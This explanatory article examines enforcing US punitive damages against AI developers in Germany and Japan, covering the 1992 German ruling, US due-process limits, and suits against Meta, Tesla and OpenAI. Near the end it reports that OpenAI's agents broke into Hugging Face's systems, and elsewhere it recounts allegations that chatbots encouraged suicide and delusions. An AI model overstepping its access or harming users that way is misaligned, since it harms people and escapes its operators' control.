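# Enforcing US punitive damages against AI developers in Germany and Japan

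## Punitive damages and the recognition of foreign judgments

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay the victim on top of compensation, to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. They are established in the law of the United States and some other common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's. Courts in Japan and most of continental Europe award only compensation and leave punishment to the criminal law. When a US court rules against a company whose property is abroad, the winner must ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Germany's highest civil court refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment in 1992, and Japan's Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 1997. Neither case concerned artificial intelligence, and no German or Japanese court appears to have ruled on a punitive award against an AI developer, meaning a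 company that builds and supplies an AI model or system, so any conclusion about AI developers is an inference from cases about other defendants.

### The kinds of award

An invented dispute shows how many kinds of payment can come out of one set of facts. An AI developer sells a bookkeeping assistant to a shopkeeper and advertises that accountants have checked it. The developer knows that no accountant has, and that the assistant makes up tax deductions. The shopkeeper runs up $45,000 in fines and repair costs and sues. The state's attorney general brings a separate suit. The courts order the following payments:

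| What the payment is for | Amount | Kind of award | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and repair costs, plus $5,000 for distress | $50,000 | Compensatory damages | The shopkeeper |
| Punishment for the false advertising | $100,000 | Punitive damages | The shopkeeper |
| Three times the $2,000 subscription fee, under a consumer statute | $6,000 | Multiple damages | The shopkeeper |
| Ten unlawful marketing messages, at $500 each under another statute | $5,000 | Statutory damages | The shopkeeper |
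| Breach of the state's advertising law | $20,000 | Civil penalty | The state |

Compensatory damages cover the victim's losses, including pain and suffering. Punitive damages also go to the victim, but they serve a different purpose. Vanleenhove (2015), in *The Current European Perspective on the Exequatur of U.S. Punitive Damages*, places them halfway between civil and criminal law, because a private person wins them in a private lawsuit but they have the same aims as a fine.

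With multiple damages, a legislature fixes the multiplier in advance. US antitrust law and the federal racketeering statute, RICO, both provide for triple damages. Only $2,000 of the shopkeeper's $6,000 compensates for a loss, and Vanleenhove counts the surplus in such awards as punitive. Statutory damages are a fixed sum per violation, which the victim can claim without proving the exact loss. They are harder to classify because $500 for a text message might be a fair estimate of a harm that nobody could measure, or it might be mostly punishment. A civil penalty is money that a court orders a defendant to pay to the state, so the shopkeeper receives none of the $20,000.

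### Why a judgment stops at the border

If the developer (now the judgment debtor) does not pay, the shopkeeper (the judgment creditor) can have court officers seize its assets, such as money in a bank or payments due from customers. Those officers have no powers in another country. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated the underlying principle from an 1892 judgment that a state's laws "have no force of themselves" outside it, and have effect elsewhere only through comity, the respect that states choose to show each other's acts.

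None of this affects enforcement within the United States, where the Constitution requires each state to honour the judgments of the others. A plaintiff who wins in Ohio can collect from the developer's bank account in California, and needs a foreign court only if the developer's US assets do not cover the debt.

A plaintiff who wins in the US may need a foreign court to both recognise and enforce the judgment. Recognition is a court's acceptance that a foreign judgment has legal effect in its country. Enforcement is the use of state power to collect the money. Suppose the developer has its seat in Osaka and asks a court there to declare that it owes the plaintiff nothing. If the court recognises the US judgment, it will treat the matter as settled and dismiss the developer's claim, even though no money has been collected.

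*Explanatory Report on the Convention of 2 July 2019* (Garcimartín and Saumier, 2020) describes enforcement as often having two stages. The creditor first obtains a declaration that the judgment is enforceable, which many countries call exequatur. Practical measures such as seizure and judicial sale follow, and by then the foreign origin of the judgment typically no longer matters. Disputes over punitive damages take place at the first stage.

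The convention in the title of their report is the Hague Judgments Convention, a treaty under which member states recognise and enforce each other's civil judgments. It applies only where both countries have joined. Vanleenhove found in 2015 that the United States had no treaty on judgments with the European Union or any of its members. The German and Japanese refusals rest on national law. The Convention is still a useful guide because it states two rules that national systems widely share, the ban on retrial and the exception for public policy.

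### No second trial, with one narrow exception

Article 4(2) of the Convention and section 723 of the German Code of Civil Procedure both forbid courts to review the merits of a foreign judgment. A judge in Munich may not ask whether the Ohio jury misunderstood the software, or whether the shopkeeper should have checked the tax return herself. Without this rule, a creditor would have to win the same case again in every country where the debtor keeps property. The judge checks only the conditions for recognition, such as whether the US court had an adequate connection to the defendant and whether the defendant had notice of the suit.

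Public policy, or *ordre public*, is the condition that lets a court examine the result of a foreign judgment and refuse the judgment if it offends the basic principles of the court's own law. *Dashed Hopes and Good Intentions* (Lutzi 2026) calls this ground a "safety valve", a phrase that goes back to International Court of Justice judge Hersch Lauterpacht in 1958. To refuse recognition on this ground, the Convention requires a result "manifestly incompatible" with public policy, and the official commentary describes the ground as a final safeguard (quoted in Cordero Moss 2024).

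A difference from domestic law cannot by itself justify refusing a foreign judgment, because legal systems differ on almost everything. To refuse every judgment that departed from local law, a judge would also have to work out how a local court would have decided, which would be the retrial that the rule against reviewing the merits forbids. Courts and scholars therefore distinguish the rules a country applies at home from the smaller core it insists on in cross-border cases. They often call this core "international" public policy, although, as Vanleenhove notes, each country defines its own. In Germany, according to Vanleenhove, enforcing large US awards for pain and suffering seems unproblematic even where a German court would have granted much less.

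Countries disagree about whether punitive damages offend the core. Lutzi lists Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and China among those whose courts still refuse them, while the highest courts of Spain, France and Italy now consider other factors, above all whether the punishment is proportionate to the compensation.

A creditor seldom loses the whole judgment, because a court can grant partial enforcement, enforcing the acceptable part and refusing the rest. In a country that rejects punitive damages, the shopkeeper could expect to collect her $50,000 and the $2,000 subscription fee. She would probably lose the $100,000 and the $4,000 added by tripling, and the court might or might not enforce the $5,000 in statutory damages. Article 10 of the Hague Convention is a separate provision that permits a court to refuse damages to the extent that they do not compensate for actual loss. Marko Jovanović,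 whose argument Lutzi summarises, thinks the drafters were right to deal with the problem separately, partly because a tailored rule encourages courts to enforce the remainder.

### Penalties owed to a foreign state

A claim to enforce the attorney general's $20,000 would usually fail before public policy became an issue. The Convention covers only "civil or commercial" matters, and Article 1 excludes revenue, customs and administrative ones. According to Garcimartín and Saumier, a claim falls outside the Convention if it derives from governmental powers that ordinary persons do not have, as does an action in which a state seeks to punish a crime with a fine. The rationale is that a state punishes in its own name and on its own territory, so a German court that collected an American penalty would be using its officers to enforce another government's punishment.

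The Convention can cover a judgment won by a public agency if the agency sued on behalf of consumers without using any special powers. If the attorney general had sued for customer refunds on those terms, the refunds might have qualified even though the penalty did not.

Punitive damages are close to this line. They are a civil matter under the test of powers, because one private party sues another. But Lutzi notes that some have placed them outside private law, and a court that took this view would not consider whether the award was proportionate. Article 10 avoids this problem by treating punitive damages as part of a civil judgment that a court may reduce.

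The Convention also excludes some purely private disputes that AI developers are likely to face, including defamation, privacy, intellectual property and most antitrust claims. It does cover physical injury and consumer contracts. A person defamed by a chatbot would have to rely on national law even to enforce one member state's judgment in another.

### The limits that the US Constitution sets

A foreign court sees only the award that has survived review in the United States, and since 1996 that review has been stricter than the reputation of American juries suggests. The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment prohibits "grossly excessive" punishment in civil cases, and the U.S. Supreme Court has explained what that phrase means mainly in three decisions.

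Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, paid about $40,750 for a new BMW and learned nine months later that it had been repainted before the sale. The repainting had cost about $601, and BMW's policy was not to disclose repairs worth less than 3 percent of a car's price. The jury awarded Gore $4,000 in compensatory damages and $4 million in punitive damages, which matched his lawyers' proposal of $4,000 for each of roughly 1,000 repainted cars sold nationwide. Another Alabama jury, in a suit over the same policy, had awarded similar compensation but no punitive damages. The Alabama Supreme Court cut Gore's punitive damages to $2 million because the jury had counted sales in other states.

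In BMW v. Gore, the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that $2 million in punitive damages, 500 times the compensation, was still too much. It told courts to weigh the blameworthiness of the conduct, the ratio between punitive damages and the harm, and the civil penalties available for comparable misconduct. Gore's harm was purely economic, and the maximum civil penalty under Alabama's deceptive trade practices law was $2,000. The Court also held that a state may not punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it took place and had no effect on the state's residents. The jury had also found BMW's German parent liable, but the Alabama Supreme Court reversed that finding because the trial court had no jurisdiction over the parent. Only the American distributor remained liable, so nobody had to ask a German court to enforce the award.

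*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) gave rough numbers for the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. State Farm had refused to settle claims against its policyholder Curtis Campbell for his $50,000 policy limit, and had told him and his wife that their assets were safe. A jury then returned a judgment of $185,849 against him, and the company's lawyer suggested that the couple put up for-sale signs. State Farm eventually paid the full judgment, but the Campbells sued over the 18 months of distress and were awarded $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages.

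The Court struck down the punitive award by six votes to three. It held that few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages "to a significant degree" will satisfy due process, and that where the compensation is already substantial, an equal sum in punitive damages may be the most the Constitution allows. It left open higher ratios where an especially bad act has caused only a small economic loss. The shopkeeper's two-to-one award would probably be safe under these limits.

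The ruling also narrowed what a jury may punish. The Utah courts had admitted evidence about 20 years of State Farm's business practices across the country, most of it unrelated to claims like the Campbells'. The Court held that a defendant should be punished for the conduct that harmed the plaintiff, and that neither dissimilar acts nor the company's wealth could support the award. The Utah Supreme Court had also reasoned that State Farm would be punished in at most one case out of every 50,000. This is a serious argument in the economics of deterrence, since a company that pays for few of its wrongs has little reason to stop unless it pays more for each. The Court replied that the point had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. That reply does not fit easily with *Gore*, where the Court had accepted that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect.

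The same Court remarked that compensation for humiliation often already contains an element of punishment, so the line between compensation and punishment is blurred even in US law. A foreign court that enforces the compensatory part of an award but not the punitive part relies on a distinction that American judges describe as unclear.

In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer urged the jurors to think of all the other smokers in Oregon. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case, because the defendant has no chance to show, for instance, that one of those people knew the risks. Jurors may still consider harm to others when judging how blameworthy the conduct was. Justice Stevens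 rejected this distinction in dissent, arguing that punitive damages, like criminal sentences, punish public harm. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether a ratio of nearly 100 to 1 was excessive.

These rulings concern relations among American states. Extending them to foreign countries is an inference, though a natural one. If it holds, an Ohio jury could not raise a punitive award because an AI developer had lawfully supplied the same model in Germany, or because the model had injured German users who were not in court. That would weaken the complaint that American juries use punitive damages to regulate the world.

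The US Supreme Court shares a second German complaint, that punitive damages serve the purposes of criminal penalties without the protections of a criminal trial. It raised this concern in *State Farm*, and the German court had given a similar reason in 1992. The Supreme Court responded by limiting the size of awards and requiring close review on appeal, whereas the German court refused enforcement. Lutzi dates the more lenient attitude of other countries' highest courts from the three American decisions. That dating fits only loosely, since Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2001, when *Gore* was the only one of the three that had been decided.

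### A company that sells in many countries

How much a foreign court's refusal to enforce punitive damages protects an AI developer depends on where the developer keeps its assets. A developer whose business and bank accounts are in California gains nothing from German or Japanese public policy, because the shopkeeper can collect the full sum in the United States. A developer in Munich that serves American customers over the internet and holds almost no assets in the United States might escape most of her award. Vanleenhove considers the position of an American competitor, who pays punitive damages for the same conduct in the same market and may fairly ask why the German company should not. Many developers fall between these cases, with customers, subsidiaries and money in several countries, some of which enforce punitive awards.

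## What US courts can order AI developers to pay

The amount a foreign court refuses to enforce depends first on how much an American jury awarded and for what. Each US state sets its own conditions for punitive damages. California's matter most for AI because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has its headquarters in San Francisco and faces most of the private suits over its products in Californian courts.

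### What a plaintiff must prove

Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, a plaintiff can recover punitive damages on top of compensation by proving with clear and convincing evidence that the defendant was guilty of "oppression, fraud, or malice". This standard is stricter than the one for compensation, where the plaintiff only has to show that her account is more likely true than not. The claim must also rest on something other than a breach of contract, so the shopkeeper with the bookkeeping assistant could not win punitive damages merely because the software fell short of the subscription terms.

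She has a good case for fraud, which means intentionally misrepresenting or concealing a material fact to deprive someone of property or legal rights or otherwise injure them. The developer knew that its claim about accountants was false and used it to get her to pay the subscription fee.

Malice means either an intention to injure or "despicable conduct" in willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. Oppression is despicable conduct that inflicts cruel and unjust hardship on someone whose rights the defendant knowingly ignores. AI developers rarely want to hurt their users, so a plaintiff with a physical or psychological injury will usually have to prove conscious disregard. A developer that never tested its product may be negligent, but punitive damages require evidence that people in the company knew of the danger and went ahead.

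In California, a corporation can owe punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent authorised or ratified the wrong, committed it personally, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. The courts count someone as a managing agent only if they have real discretion over company policy. Suppose that, to meet a deadline, an engineer disables a filter that stops conversations about self-harm, and nobody above her finds out. A victim could recover compensation from the company but probably not punitive damages. Punitive damages would become possible if the head of product had read the test results and approved the launch anyway. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, expects records of internal warnings, testing and product decisions to weigh heavily with judges and juries, and AI companies produce many such records.

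Proving product liability is not enough to win punitive damages. In a strict liability claim, a plaintiff needs to show only that the product was defective and caused her injury, however careful the manufacturer was, so a jury can find a defect without deciding whether the manufacturer acted with malice. Plaintiffs often seek punitive damages by repeating their negligence allegations and adding that the company knew of the defect. Faegre Drinker's *Florida Courts of Appeal Scrutinizing Punitive Damages Claims* (2025), a commentary by a law firm that defends manufacturers, reports that this has sometimes worked, but that two Florida appeals courts have recently required more.

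In California, relatives who sue for their own loss in a wrongful-death action ordinarily cannot recover punitive damages. Section 3294 makes an exception where the death resulted from a homicide for which the defendant has been convicted of a felony. The dead person's own claim passes separately to the estate or the heirs, and it can carry punitive damages for wrongs that harmed the person before death. These two kinds of claim explain why Matthew and Maria Raine, whose teenage son Adam died by suicide in 2025, are suing OpenAI both individually and as his successors in interest, as the heading of Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* states.

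According to the notes in Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, a standard California jury instruction, jurors may hear evidence of a defendant's finances only after they have awarded actual damages and found oppression, fraud or malice.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

A Los Angeles jury went through both stages in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as KGM, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. She said that compulsive use had worsened her mental health, including depression and a distorted view of her body. The jurors found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*, report that KGM had to prove only that this negligence was a "substantial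 factor" in her harm, not its sole cause. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

Her lawyers focused on design because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. They attacked the endless feed, the autoplaying videos and the notifications, and jurors had to disregard the content of the posts she saw. To prove malice, the lawyers relied on internal documents. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), one Meta document tied success with teenagers to recruiting them before their teens. Another recorded that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13.

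The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and, after finding malice, $3 million in punitive damages. Meta must pay 70 per cent of the total and YouTube 30 per cent, or about $4.2 million and $1.8 million. KGM's lawyer, Mark Lanier, had stressed the companies' wealth to the jurors and said afterwards that he had expected a larger sum. One juror said the jury had wanted the companies "to feel it". But $3 million is hardly noticeable for companies worth trillions of dollars, so a finding of malice does not guarantee a large award.

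The one-to-one ratio makes the punitive award hard to attack as unconstitutionally large, because the US Supreme Court suggested that ratio in *State Farm* for cases with substantial compensation. The companies probably have a better chance on appeal if they contest liability. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (630 KHOW, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

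KGM's trial was a test case for about 2,000 others. If all those plaintiffs won the same $6 million, the total would be about $12 billion. That is unlikely, because the claims differ and many will settle or fail, but modest awards can still add up for a product with many users. A chatbot maker may also have a weaker defence than Meta had. Legal experts whom Olson cites say that Section 230 does not protect AI companies, because their models write the content themselves. If courts agree, a plaintiff could ask the jury to judge the chatbot's words, which KGM could not do with the posts in her feed.

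### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the closest case to a punitive award against an AI developer, because Tesla built the driver-assistance software at issue. In April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

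In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Total compensation was about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million, and the jury awarded a further $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). It has since settled at least four other Autopilot suits.

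Florida's test is worded differently from California's but is no easier to meet. The plaintiff must prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, and Florida's Supreme Court has required a disregard for human life comparable to manslaughter. Six months before the Miami verdict, a Florida appeal court applied that test to another fatal Autopilot crash from 2019, in which Jeremy Banner's Model 3 hit a truck. The court refused to let the estate seek punitive damages. Tampa Free Press' *Florida Appeals Court Shields Tesla From Punitive Damages* (2025) reported the decision. The court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and complied with industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it.

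The two outcomes are hard to reconcile, and Tesla's supporters rely on the earlier one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three trade associations, calls the facts nearly identical and asks the appeal court to strike out the punitive award. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argues that Tesla misrepresented Autopilot's abilities to the public and that this played an integral part in the crash. That argument also matters for AI products other than cars, because a developer that prints careful warnings may still face punitive damages if its advertising or its chief executive promises more than the product can do.

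Judge Beth Bloom upheld the award in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it, and Tesla appealed. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, so much of the money now depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. Bloom compared the $200 million in punitive damages with the full $129 million, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1, which is within the cap. The Chamber compares it with Tesla's $42.57 million share, which gives a ratio of about 4.7 to 1 and a cap of $127.71 million.

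*Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2023) supports the Chamber. In that case, Florida's Supreme Court judged whether a punitive award was proportionate by comparing it with compensation after the reduction for shared fault. The Chamber adds that, on Bloom's approach, a company 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss could owe $3 million in punitive damages although it owed only $10,000 in compensation. The Chamber's argument is strong on the Florida cap but weaker on the Constitution, because the US Supreme Court's test compares punitive damages with the harm the plaintiff suffered, and the plaintiffs here suffered $129 million of harm no matter how many people caused it.

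The appeal could end in several ways:

| Outcome of the appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla is not liable for the crash | $0 | $0 |
| Tesla is liable, but Florida law rules out punitive damages | $0 | $42.57 million |
| The Constitution allows only an amount equal to Tesla's share of the compensation | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Florida's cap applies to Tesla's share of the compensation | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
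| The judgment stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |

The appeal court could also order a new trial or reduce the compensatory damages. Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge to cut these to no more than $69 million before the division of fault. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation, and they want the punitive award cut to three times Tesla's share of the compensation if the court upholds liability. According to the same article, the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled yet.

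### Private suits against chatbot makers

As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have awarded punitive damages against the maker of a chatbot. Press reports describe complaints, procedural rulings and settlements. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families in San Francisco were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

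The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not to end Adam's conversations about self-harm. If the Raines can prove this and show that senior staff made the choice knowingly, they would have some of the evidence needed to establish conscious disregard.

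Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits in California on 6 November 2025. According to Tech Justice Law, the plaintiffs are people who survived delusional episodes and families of people who died by suicide, and their losses include involuntary commitment to hospital, damage to their careers and debt. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without adequate safety testing. At least one of the complaints includes requests for both money and a court order to change OpenAI's conduct.

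The San Francisco Superior Court (2026) now handles many of these cases together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. One judge can therefore settle common questions, such as which internal documents OpenAI must hand over, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim for damages. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expect them to join the proceeding. The allegations in three of them include manslaughter (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Alleging manslaughter in a civil complaint does not trigger the exception in section 3294, which requires a felony conviction.

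Some suits concern people who never used the chatbot. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). The son's own estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the parallel state suit was not a reason to dismiss the federal one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide who was at fault.

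The earliest suits of this kind targeted Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, and Google, which had supported it. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle claims by families in Florida and other states on undisclosed terms. By settling, a developer avoids a public finding of malice. A settlement also has no separate punitive part, so a German or Japanese court asked to enforce it would probably treat it as an ordinary debt.

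Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, the US subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. It alleged that ChatGPT had in effect practised law without a licence by helping a woman reopen a disability claim she had already settled, which left the insurer to answer a stream of court filings. It asked for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which Japanese courts would refuse to enforce. The punitive damages are about 33 times the compensation, so the insurer, whose loss is purely financial, would probably have to rely on the exception that *State Farm* left for small economic losses.

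### Plaintiffs from other countries

Several plaintiffs from abroad have sued in California. One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His family's lawyers say ChatGPT had convinced him that life was suffering. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports a similar claim by a Canadian mother over her daughter's death. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that seven families of mass-shooting victims say OpenAI knew of the attacker's violent conversations and decided not to warn the police.

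Their reasons can only be inferred, but California has obvious attractions for them. OpenAI has its headquarters there, so a Californian judgment can be enforced directly against its assets, while an American court would first have to recognize a judgment from Beirut. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents before trial, which is often the only way to prove what managers knew. American lawyers commonly work for a share of the award, so a family can sue without paying fees in advance. The coordinated proceeding lets new plaintiffs benefit from work that other plaintiffs' lawyers have already done. Punitive damages are a further attraction, and they make it easier to find a lawyer willing to take the risk.

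An American court can decline a case that belongs more naturally in another country, and it gives less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of court than to a local one's. It would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that its home city is an inconvenient place for a trial. A more serious risk for foreign plaintiffs is that a Californian judge might apply the law of the place where the victim lived and died to some issues, possibly including damages. Section 3294 might then not govern the award.

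### Suits by US states

US states have also sued OpenAI, and would keep any civil penalties they win. Florida filed first, in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits that share large passages of text. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while its products encouraged violence and suicide and gave dangerous medical advice (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also object to the collection of children's data and to poor tax advice, which is the harm the shopkeeper suffered.

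The states draw on OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. California sued over the break-in in November, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

Juries in such cases have already ordered payments much larger than the private awards. The day before the verdict for KGM, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under state consumer protection law for failing to protect children from predators. In October 2026 Meta incurred a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico after a jury found that it had misled users about Facebook's privacy practices. The case arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The penalty is about 6,000 times Meta's share of the Los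 Angeles verdict and about 100 times the whole Tesla judgment. Olson reports that Meta expects to win on appeal and that legal experts expect at least a reduction.

Consumer statutes often set a penalty for each violation, and a digital product can produce millions of violations, so the total can be very large. At a hypothetical rate of $5,000 per misled user, misleading five million users would bring $25 billion in penalties. A private plaintiff's punitive damages, in contrast, must be proportionate to that plaintiff's own harm.

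State penalties could still affect private awards indirectly. One of the three factors in *BMW v. Gore* is the size of civil penalties for comparable misconduct. In the Tesla case, the Chamber uses this factor to argue for a reduction, because federal vehicle-safety law caps the penalty for a related series of violations at $105 million. If a large part of Meta's $25 billion penalty survives, plaintiffs who accuse an AI developer of deceiving users could cite it to support a larger award.

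## Enforcing a US punitive award in Germany

To enforce an American judgment in Germany, the creditor must bring a separate lawsuit against the debtor in a German court and obtain a declaration that the judgment is enforceable, as von Hennigs' *Enforcement of US Judgments in Germany* (2016) explains. Sections 722 and 723 of the Code of Civil Procedure govern this action. The creditor sues where the debtor has its seat or, if it has no seat in Germany, where it has assets. An AI developer based in Munich could therefore face such an action, as could a Californian developer with a bank account in Frankfurt.

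Section 723 bars a German judge from retrying the case, and from enforcing the American decision before it is final under the law of the court that issued it (CMS, *§ 722 Vollstreckbarkeit ausländischer Urteile*, which gives the text in German and English). A German court would therefore not enforce the verdicts against Meta, YouTube and Tesla while their appeals are pending.

According to Mondaq's *Germany Enforcement of Foreign Judgments Guide*, a settlement generally does not count as a judgment unless the foreign court has reviewed its legality. A family that settles privately with a chatbot maker would have to sue on the contract if the company did not pay. American judges often have to approve settlements of children's claims, so some of those might count as judgments.

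### The conditions in section 328

A foreign judgment that meets the conditions of section 328 has legal effect in Germany automatically, but enforcing it requires a further judgment, as Global Legal Post's *Germany* notes. In the enforcement action, the judge checks whether the foreign judgment meets these conditions, four of which matter most in a damages case.

The American court must be one that would have had jurisdiction under German procedural law, according to Mondaq's *Germany Enforcement of Foreign Judgments Defences*. The German judge must examine this even if the debtor doesn't raise it. German rules let a victim sue where the defendant acted or where the injury occurred, so an Ohio court's judgment for the shopkeeper should pass. A Californian judgment for a Canadian user injured in Canada might fail if the Munich developer's only link with California was that it also sold subscriptions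 there.

The defendant must also have received proper notice of the suit in time to defend itself. The defendant has to raise this objection itself, and can do so only if it took no part in the American case. A plaintiff who bypasses the official channels for delivering court papers in Germany therefore risks winning a default judgment that she cannot enforce there.

Reciprocity means that courts in the jurisdiction that issued the judgment would enforce a comparable German judgment. Each American state has its own law on foreign judgments, so reciprocity can differ between states. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, must have been satisfied that reciprocity existed with California in 1992, since it enforced part of a Californian judgment.

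The remaining condition is that enforcement must not violate German public policy, which above all protects the fundamental rights in the constitution. Judges also consider how closely the facts are connected with Germany. Punitive awards usually fail the public policy condition.

### The Californian judgment of 1985

The 1992 case concerned a man who had sexually abused a boy under 14 in Stockton, California, where both lived. The man was German by birth and had also become a US citizen. An American court sentenced him to a long prison term, but he left the country in May 1984 and settled in Germany, where he owned land. The boy sued him in California as John Doe. According to Quimbee's *Re the Enforcement of a U.S. Judgment*, the man received the complaint before he left and did not appear at the trial.

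On 24 April 1985 the Californian court awarded the boy $750,260. The judgment contained no detailed account of the facts or the reasons. The journal Streit, which published extracts from the German ruling in 1993, reports that the German judges learned from the transcript of the hearing how the court had arrived at the total:

- $260 for past medical treatment
- $100,000 for future medical care
- $50,000 for the cost of placing the boy in care
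- $200,000 for anxiety, pain and suffering
- $400,000 in punitive damages

Three German courts then reached three different results:

| Court | Compensatory damages enforced | Punitive damages enforced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düsseldorf Regional Court, April 1990 | $350,260 | $400,000 | $750,260 |
| Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court, May 1991 | $220,260 | $55,065 | $275,325 |
| Federal Court of Justice, June 1992 | $350,260 | $0 | $350,260 |

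The Higher Regional Court reduced both the compensation and the punitive damages. It allowed $55,065 in punitive damages, exactly a quarter of the compensation it allowed, so it apparently accepted some punishment in proportion to the compensation. Both sides appealed. The Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce any of the punitive damages but restored all the compensation, so John Doe could collect about $75,000 more than the Higher Regional Court had allowed.

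The Federal Court of Justice enforced compensation far above German levels. Ungerer, in *German Law's Dilemma with Punitive Damages*, reports that German courts in the 1980s awarded the equivalent of at most €5,000 for pain and suffering in sexual abuse cases, yet the court enforced $200,000. It also accepted the $100,000 for future treatment, although Californian law did not require the boy to have a definite plan to undergo it. Streit's summary links the court's acceptance of the high award for pain and suffering to the case's weak connection with Germany, since the abuse happened in California, where both the abuser and the boy lived. An AI developer that designed and tested its product in Munich would have a closer connection, and could argue that a German court should scrutinise a very large American award for distress more strictly. That argument would be new, and the 1992 decision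 does not favour it.

### Why the court refused the $400,000

The court identified four purposes of American punitive damages: to punish the wrongdoer and satisfy the victim's desire for revenge, to deter the wrongdoer and others, to reward the victim for enforcing the law, and to add to compensation that would otherwise be inadequate, for instance because the victim lacks social security. According to the court, only the last purpose had a place in the German law of damages.

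German damages restore the victim to the position she would have been in without the wrong, and must not leave her richer. The court traced this rule to the principle of proportionality, which it regarded as part of the rule of law. It accepted that two companies may agree on a penalty for breach of contract, but it would not allow a penalty for a tort, such as an injury or a fraud.

The court reserved punishment for criminal law. A convicted offender pays a fine to the state, and the constitution requires that the act was already a crime when it was committed and bars the state from punishing it twice. A claimant who collects a penalty in a civil court in effect acts as a private prosecutor, which the judges found incompatible with the state's monopoly on prosecution. They also ruled out deterrence as an aim of private law.

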